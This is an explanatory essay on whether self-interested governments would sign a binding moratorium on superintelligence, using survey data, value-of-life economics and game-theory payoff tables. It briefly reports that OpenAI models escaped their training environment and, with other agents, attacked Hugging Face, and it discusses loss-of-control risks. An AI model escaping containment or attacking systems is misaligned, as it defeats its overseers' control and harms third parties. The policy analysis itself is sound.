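# A binding international moratorium on dangerous AI development: whether self-interested governments would sign one

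## The proposal and the argument for it

A binding international moratorium on dangerous AI development is a proposed treaty under which states would stop developing AI beyond a defined line until they can do so safely. Its main purpose is to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building one in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition. The treaty's supporters fear that building ASI would lead to loss of control, in which nobody can stop or correct an AI system. Many of them think human extinction would follow.

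One argument for the treaty is that even a government that cares nothing for foreigners and distrusts its rivals should want the halt out of self-interest, because an out-of-control superintelligence would kill that government's citizens along with everyone else. If that is right, getting a treaty is largely a matter of convincing governments of the danger. Otherwise, a government could fully understand the danger and still build superintelligence.

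### What kind of measure it is

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development, lasting until stated conditions hold. Most proposals envision an end to the agreement because broad limits on AI also forgo its benefits (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The 2025 Statement sets two conditions: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. In the institute's press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In practice, such a demand would have much the same effect as a moratorium, because nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be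 controllable, and a developer under such a rule would therefore have to stop.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge. States take the difference seriously. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that at a UN conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of legally binding rules, and arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The forum needs every member's consent, so the conference settled for two more years of work on proposals that might be optional. This is a recent case of major powers declining to accept binding limits on a military use of AI, though a supporter of the AI treaty would answer that autonomous weapons do not threaten their owners with extinction.

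No one can force companies to comply with a voluntary pause. A domestic ban is legally binding in only one country, so its effect depends on how far behind other countries are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if only the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

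Rules on deployment apply later still, when a finished system goes on sale or into use. In September 2026, the office of Finland's president released a statement asking developers to test their systems before release and admit independent evaluators. Twenty countries and the European Union endorsed it, but the United States and China did not, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Supporters of a moratorium think release is too late to step in, and want the halt to come before training. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

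### How the proposal developed

The recent history starts with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it collected more than 31,000 signatures. It called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market. The letter did not ask governments to sign an agreement, so it did not need to explain why they would.

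Later in 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI firm Conjecture, wrote the fallback out as treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The treaty would set a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. States would prohibit anything above it, including military projects. An international agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely. Later drafts also include a measurable limit and a condition for lifting it.

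The argument from self-interest reached a wide audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky founded. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI using anything like present methods, everyone will die. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that it proposes an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of such chips. More mainstream AI safety organisations share much of the book's fear, but according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, they think these policies would be impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy if they were implemented.

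The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It is one sentence long, which helps explain how Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign it alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute reports 71,390 signatures on the Statement's site but 134,015 in its list of open letters. A month later MIRI's governance team, Scher and colleagues, published a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. Its fifteen articles would cap training, require monitoring of AI chips and restrict research. The team conceded at once that the political will for it did not exist.

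In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published in February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to take the lead. Miotti, by then head of the campaign group ControlAI, published a series of essays that September. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for "pacing" AI development, and Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that developing superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the extinction threat it poses. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, pressed governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

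His design had changed since 2023. The earlier treaty was open to all states and anticipated an international agency. In the later plan, which has no global regulator, strong countries ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and deter everybody else. He says that Alex Sobel MP introduced a British bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to champion an international ban, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation with similar aims in Washington.

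The Indian Express reports that by late 2026 the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, write and run code, act autonomously across the internet and help design their successors. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, published by Common Dreams, describes how in July OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and, with a large collective of other agents, attacked the technology firm Hugging Face for several days before the company raised the alarm.

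### The argument step by step

The argument treats each state as a rational actor, a single decision-maker that picks the option with the best expected result by its own values. Its steps follow in order, with the later section that tests each one given in brackets.

1. Superintelligence, if anyone builds it, may kill the builder's own citizens. (*What the risk, and the benefits given up, are worth to a government*)
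2. No state can exempt itself, either by owning the system or by staying out of the race. (*Unequal rivals, uncertain odds and a race that lasts years*; for outsiders, *Keeping signatories in and outsiders from building*)
3. A government values its citizens' survival above supremacy over its rivals. (*What the risk, and the benefits given up, are worth to a government*; for real governments, *Whether governments believe the danger and can act on it*)
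4. Its rivals reason alike. (*When both powers are better off stopping*)
5. Each party can check that the others comply. (*How each side could check the other*)
6. Therefore each signs. (*What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused*)

The first two premises explain why supporters want a treaty when each state could hold back on its own. Building a superintelligence would not protect a country from it, and neither would refraining, because, as Scher and colleagues argue, anyone who builds one anywhere threatens everyone. A state's restraint therefore protects its citizens only if the other states refrain too.

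Yudkowsky and Soares draw the boldest conclusion from this, that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. On their book's companion website, under *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that an informed government would have no incentive to rush ahead and would "desperately wish to sign onto a treaty" out of fear for its own life. Their example is North Korea, which flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never fired one at an enemy, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust.

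The example does not fully support the argument. A leader who fires a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed enemy can foresee the retaliation, but a government that doubts the worst predictions about superintelligence sees building it as a gamble with a very large prize. North Korea accepted serious risks when it built the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to try building AI if it had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they reject those odds, arguing that no one is remotely close to being able to harness a superintelligence and that building one would be suicide. Their claim about informed nations therefore depends on catastrophe being nearly certain, and it applies only to governments that share that estimate.

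Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and they hold that even this should be enough to persuade governments to halt development. Their argument allows for a good deal of doubt about the danger, but it relies far more on premise 3, since the state must now turn down a gamble that it would probably win. It also fits awkwardly with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect that some state might defect at 5 percent, while Scher and colleagues want every state to sign at 10 percent. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what the most reckless state would do, and Scher and colleagues are mostly judging what governments ought to do. The prediction still matters, because a treaty has to hold against the most reckless state as well.

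The condition "if they understand the threat" also makes the claim hard to test, because a supporter can attribute any refusal to ignorance. A fair test would need a government that accepts the high estimate of the danger and then has to choose whether to sign, and there has not been a clear case. Scher and colleagues themselves judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

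If a state remains unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the other powers announce that they regard any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and are ready to use force. This might well work, but the state would be yielding to the coalition rather than acting out of fear of superintelligence, and the six steps above do not describe that case.

### Two versions of the race

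Premises 4 and 5 concern what each state expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can represent this in a table. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to halt or race. The table ranks the four possible results for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other state's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
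| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt, rival halts | 3 | 4 |
| Race, rival halts | 4 | 3 |
| Race, rival races | 2 | 2 |
| Halt, rival races | 1 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, though both would prefer to halt together and get 3. A mutual halt is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by cheating.

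In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, the top two outcomes swap ranks. A state now does better to halt if its rival halts (4 against 3), but it still does better to race if its rival races (2 against 1), so both halting and both racing are equilibria. A state that would much rather halt will still race if it expects the other to cheat, so even in this game the first three premises are not enough to get anyone to sign. The argument also needs premises 4 and 5 to give each state confidence that the other will comply.

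Supporters of the treaty are in effect claiming that the race is a trust dilemma, or would become one if governments grasped the danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a coordination problem in which no one has an interest in building machines that go rogue, but AI has real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed the trust-dilemma ranking almost exactly when he said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt, who reports the remark, saw no sign that companies can or will pause on their own. He also granted that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. That incentive pushes "race, rival halts" back to the top of the ranking.

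*Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but argues that each is even more afraid of the other getting it first. According to the paper, the first to build it would have an almost unlimited monopoly and the loser would be finished, so each has reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to get ahead. If this is true of both governments, they would race despite knowing the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how informed nations would behave.

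Neither column fits Yudkowsky and Soares's odds. If every superintelligence kills everyone, the three rows in which somebody races all have the same outcome and tie for last. Halting is then never worse than racing, whatever the rival does, and losing the race is no worse than winning it because there is no prize. The disagreement with the Lowy Institute is therefore partly about how states behave and partly about whether the winner would survive to benefit from its monopoly.

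A treaty would have to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state already wants to keep the agreement, so verification, or checking that the other state is keeping it too, may be enough to hold it together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would cheat even if it were sure the other would comply, so the treaty would also have to make a state worse off if it cheats.

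## What the risk, and the benefits given up, are worth to a government

Governments trade money against lives when they set rules for roads, air pollution or medicines, and economists have a standard method for pricing that trade. By that method, a government that cares only about its living citizens should make large sacrifices to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe. The case for halting development is less clear, because a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill many of those citizens.

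### Pricing a small risk of death

The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and is not a price for any particular person.

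US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP per person is around $85,000, so a government using its own figures should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove that risk. But GDP is an annual figure, while the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones suggests that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year could be appropriate, before allowing for how well the spending works.

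He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a country will bear costs on this scale to avoid a risk well below 1 percent, at least when people are already dying, though he does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The method is less reliable for large risks. For a 10 percent risk, the same multiplication gives $1 million a person, or nearly 12 years of GDP per head, which no country could pay. It also gives the same value to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies and the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many governments would think the first much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild, and for them the standard price is too low.

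### How much to spend on making AI safer

In Jones's model, a representative citizen divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of *T* years, and either kills everyone or passes. Spending an amount *x* lowers it according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and *T* is ten years. The baseline also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, that a life is worth 180 times average annual consumption, and that future generations have no weight. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

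A rough test explains this large number. Spending is worthwhile if the product of its effectiveness (0.5), the number of years (10) and the value of the removable risk (about 0.6 of a year's GDP) exceeds 1. Here the product is 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including 0 to 2 percent for the risk. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in 65.1 percent of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. In 33.1 percent of the runs the best amount was nothing, generally because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he raised the top of the risk range to 10 percent, the share of runs that justified spending at least 1 percent rose to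 86.5 percent.

These results depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, but not on high estimates of the danger or on concern for unborn generations. They are a strong reason to spend much more on safety but a weaker reason for a moratorium, because Jones assumes in this paper that someone will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. The model leaves out the main drawback of a moratorium, which is that it postpones the benefits of AI.

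### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

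The survey asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. A government multiplying probabilities by losses should arguably use the mean, which is nearly twice the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

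These numbers are weak evidence about catastrophe probability (*q*), the chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control or extinction. The question was about AI advances in general, so a researcher who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence could give a low answer even if they think superintelligence would be deadly. Respondents may also have assumed that governments would step in, whereas a government considering a halt needs to know the risk if it doesn't step in. Some of the outcomes in the question leave people alive, so multiplying the whole 10 percent by the value of a life overstates the expected loss of life.

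Portfolio reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous round for framing the question in a way that inflates the danger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author replied to critics in general that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Wording did affect the answers elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

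The researchers also disagree with each other. The blogger Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more, and he concludes that the field has no consensus for an outsider to trust. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

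Other surveys measure different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such an event might frighten a government into acting, but it would be very far from extinction. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People with quite different estimates of the risk could share that opinion about policy.

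The disagreement about the size of the risk matters less for safety spending than for a halt. Jones's baseline risk is 1 percent, and a quarter of the researchers put the risk at that level or lower, so a government could side with fairly optimistic experts and still find that it spends too little on safety. Whether it should forgo superintelligence depends much more on whether the risk is 1, 10 or 25 percent.

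### What a halt gives up

An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), compares the danger with the benefits. Its simplest model supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss equivalent to 6 percent of consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10 percent, so it is worth doing. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss rises to 12 percent and the country should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how a modest disagreement about the danger can reverse the decision.

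How long to continue at the lower risk depends on how much people still want extra money once they are rich, which economists describe with a number, γ. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent.

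Jones's second model fits the treaty debate better, because the risk comes once, when society adopts the AI. He calculated the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, assuming that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
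| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, since at 1 or below people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. At 2 or 3, a government that believed the survey's median estimate of a 10 percent risk would refuse superintelligence if it brought only wealth, no matter how much, but would accept it if it also halved the death rate. Extra wealth is worth less and less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life offset the risk of extinction directly, because both affect how long people can expect to live.

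This complicates the third premise of the argument for a treaty, that a government values its citizens' survival above supremacy over its rivals. A government could accept that premise and still build superintelligence for the medicine it could produce. The formula behind the table also counts people born later, but with Jones's numbers it gives the same result as a formula for living people who discount the future by 1 percent a year, so the table applies to a government that counts only its living citizens. However, the table compares building now with never building, and most proposed moratoriums fall somewhere in between.

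### The case for building it fairly soon

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger widely known, takes the argument about medical benefits further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), he considers only people alive today and points out that about 170,000 of them die every day. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that might kill them, knowing that the disease will kill them without it.

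His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. A safe superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 years of life. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *q*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *q* below about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

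Few people would accept a 97 percent chance of dying this year for a 3 percent chance of living for centuries, and a government that offered its citizens that bet would not deserve their trust. The 97 percent limit follows from treating a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom acknowledges this and adds models in which extra years are worth less and less. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway, though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The paper is still a serious challenge to the idea that self-interest alone favours a halt, because even the lower limit of 33 percent is above most researchers' estimates of the risk.

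A government can also choose to wait. If safety research lowers *q* over time, a delay improves the chance of surviving the launch, but people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best waiting times. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. At 5 percent, it is best not to wait. If research makes no progress, launching immediately is best even at 95 percent, because waiting does not lower the risk.

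Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder worried that people who care mainly about their own survival should gamble even more, because they will die anyway if nothing changes, whereas humanity could wait. This is a problem for an argument that relies on rulers fearing for their own lives. An elderly leader who believed that superintelligence was dangerous but could also cure aging might want it sooner than the country did.

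### When a year's delay pays

A short calculation gives the price of waiting. Let *m* be the chance that an average citizen dies of ordinary causes in a year, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would end such deaths. If the government launches today, each citizen survives with probability 1 − q. If it waits a year, each citizen must first survive the year, with probability 1 − m, and then face a new, lower risk, q′. Waiting is better if

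(1 − m)(1 − q′) > 1 − q

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it cuts *q* by more than about m(1 − q), an approximation that holds because *m* is small. In the United States *m* is about 0.9 percent, or some three million deaths a year. With *q* at 10 percent, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.9% × 0.9, or about 0.8 percentage points, from 10 percent to 9.2 percent.

| Risk if launched today (*q*) | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk removed |
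| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.89 points | 89% |
| 5% | 0.86 points | 17% |
| 10% | 0.81 points | 8% |
| 20% | 0.72 points | 4% |
| 50% | 0.45 points | 1% |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 0.1% |

If someone thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, even slight progress in safety research is enough to justify waiting, but if they put the risk at 1 percent, the research would have to remove almost all of the danger within a year. This explains much of the disagreement between the treaty's supporters and those who would continue development, even when both care only about saving lives.

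The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A safe superintelligence ends ordinary deaths for everyone as soon as it arrives. If it only halved them, and every year of life counted equally, the fall needed at a *q* of 10 percent would drop from 0.81 to about 0.36 points.
- Only survival counts. If life would also become much better, waiting would cost more. If people cared less about the distant future, it would cost less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.
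- Nothing else becomes more dangerous during the delay. A greater risk of war or of an engineered pandemic would add to *m*.
- The government knows *q* and how fast it is falling, which no government does.
- It can choose the launch date without a rival building superintelligence first.

The choice of *m* makes a large difference. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses 2.5 percent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But most deaths come late in life, and far fewer than 2.5 percent of people now die each year. If the risk is 10 percent, the survey's median, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula gives no wait with *m* at 2.5 percent and a wait of about three years with *m* at 0.9 percent. The lower figure is better for short delays, though it becomes too low for long ones as the people alive today grow old. Bostrom's short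 waiting times are therefore partly a result of his simplified death rate.

If the risk is moderate, a long halt has to reduce it a great deal to be worthwhile. At a death rate of 0.9 percent a year, almost 9 percent of today's citizens would die during a ten-year halt. If the risk *q* started at 10 percent, the halt would have to bring it below 1.5 percent to make up for those deaths. A halt of more than about 12 years could not make up for the deaths during it, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. If *q* started at 50 percent, a ten-year halt would only need to bring it down to 45 percent.

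A national average also hides a conflict between generations. Healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a year, so at a *q* of 10 percent they gain from a year's delay that cuts the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would break even only if the delay removed the whole risk. Not everyone reasons this way. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls speeding up AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

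### Why the value of a halt depends on safety work

A permanent halt would remove the danger, and Jones's table suggests that it would be the right choice if superintelligence offered only wealth and the risk were 10 percent. After a temporary halt, the country would still face the risk. If safety research stopped along with everything else, the country would lose about nine in every thousand citizens for each year of the halt, on the assumptions above, without reducing the danger. The halt could even make things worse. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving less time for anyone to adapt.

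He also thinks that most of the useful delay comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, has been built. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward, they can test the real system and use it to help with safety research. In his examples, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and a few percent a year after that. He chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

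The moratorium's supporters want to stop earlier than Bostrom proposes, because they think a system dangerous enough to be worth studying might escape the people studying it. Bostrom's plan needs developers to keep a very capable AI contained throughout the pause. Governments have good reason to doubt that developers can, after OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But if Bostrom is right about the pace of research, it will go more slowly during an earlier halt. The halt must then last longer, and more people will die of ordinary causes before it ends.

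*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models a case in which researchers test the system as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they do not. When AGI is available from the start, the average wait is 2.7 years if the true risk begins at 20 percent and 8.9 years if it begins at 99 percent. This favours a treaty that ends when the evidence is good enough over one that lasts for a set number of years. It also means that a treaty restricting AI research, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues, has to allow enough of the safety research that would make the halt worthwhile.

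## When both powers are better off stopping

The calculations so far assume that a government can choose when to build superintelligence without a rival getting there first. A government that would rather wait may still build if it fears that another country won't. Advocates of racing think this fear rules out a treaty, but several writers have modeled it with game theory and concluded that both powers would do better to stop and could trust each other to stay stopped.

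### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improved very quickly. He argued that nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories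 could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind might mean staying behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would expect the other to be tempted too. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a healthy lead instead, use part of it for safety work, and use their power to impose safety rules on everyone else. That plan requires a long lead. Scher and colleagues later estimated the American lead at six months, which would cover only one safety delay of the length Aschenbrenner gave as an example.

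Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. Those who fear superintelligence most think that building one amounts to using it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, the other country has no time to respond by building its own. Ash concludes that mutual restraint cannot work unless governments put the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

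American think tanks also oppose a halt. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the danger. Castro (2025) argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind, and recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. The American Enterprise Institute answered the Statement on Superintelligence within five days. Its reply, which appears on the news site Ground News as *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025), treats the Statement as a repeat of the 2023 call for a pause and, as the title indicates, objects that a ban would hold up progress.

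ITIF's warning about China applies to a country that halts alone. Halting alone is a state's worst outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so the warning does not help decide which one describes the race. Aschenbrenner's objection is more serious, because a government could be tempted to break out even if it knew its rival had stopped.

### A game with four payoffs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* tests that objection with a small model. Two states each decide whether to halt or build. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it gains *V*, and its rival loses *L*. With probability *q*, the builder loses control and both states lose *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the first system determines the outcome for both.

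The table gives one state's payoffs, with numbers for the case in which *V* and *L* are both 1 and *D* is 20.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Payoff | *q* = 2% | *q* = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt, rival halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build, rival halts | (1 − q)V − qD | 0.58 | −1.1 |
| Build, rival builds | (1 − q)(V − L)/2 − qD | −0.4 | −2 |
| Halt, rival builds | −(1 − q)L − qD | −1.38 | −2.9 |

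The two powers face a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is 2 percent but a trust dilemma if it is 10 percent, because at the higher risk a state whose rival has halted is worse off if it builds.

The change comes at the point where building alone stops being worthwhile. Halting gives 0 and building alone gives (1 − q)V − qD, so a state prefers to keep the agreement if qD is greater than (1 − q)V. Rearranging gives

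q > V/(V + D)

Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if *D* equals *V*, meaning extinction is exactly as bad as victory is good. If extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good (*D* = 9*V*), the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The LessWrong post treats nine as a conservative ratio and 99 as a plausible one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a reckless state that gambles at a risk of 5 percent. By the same formula, that state must think extinction is less than 19 times as bad as victory is good.

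*L*, which measures how bad defeat would be, does not appear in the formula because a rival that has stopped cannot defeat anyone. A state keeps the agreement if it would not build superintelligence even without a rival. Fear of losing the race can stop a government from trusting an agreement, but it gives the government no reason to break one it believes the other side is keeping.

### How sure each side must be

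If the rival is building, a state in this model does better to build as well, unless catastrophe is certain. The rival's project already threatens everyone, and if the rival keeps control of its AI, a state that hasn't built its own is certain to lose. Building gives it an even chance of winning. Mutual racing is therefore also an equilibrium, so each state has to judge how likely it is that the other has really stopped.

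The same payoffs show how likely that must be. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has stopped. Two quantities matter:

- *a* is what a state gains by joining in if the rival is building, which is (1 − q)(V + L)/2.
- *b* is what it saves by holding back if the rival has stopped, which is qD − (1 − q)V.

Holding back is better if pb is greater than (1 − p)a, so the state halts if

p > a/(a + b)

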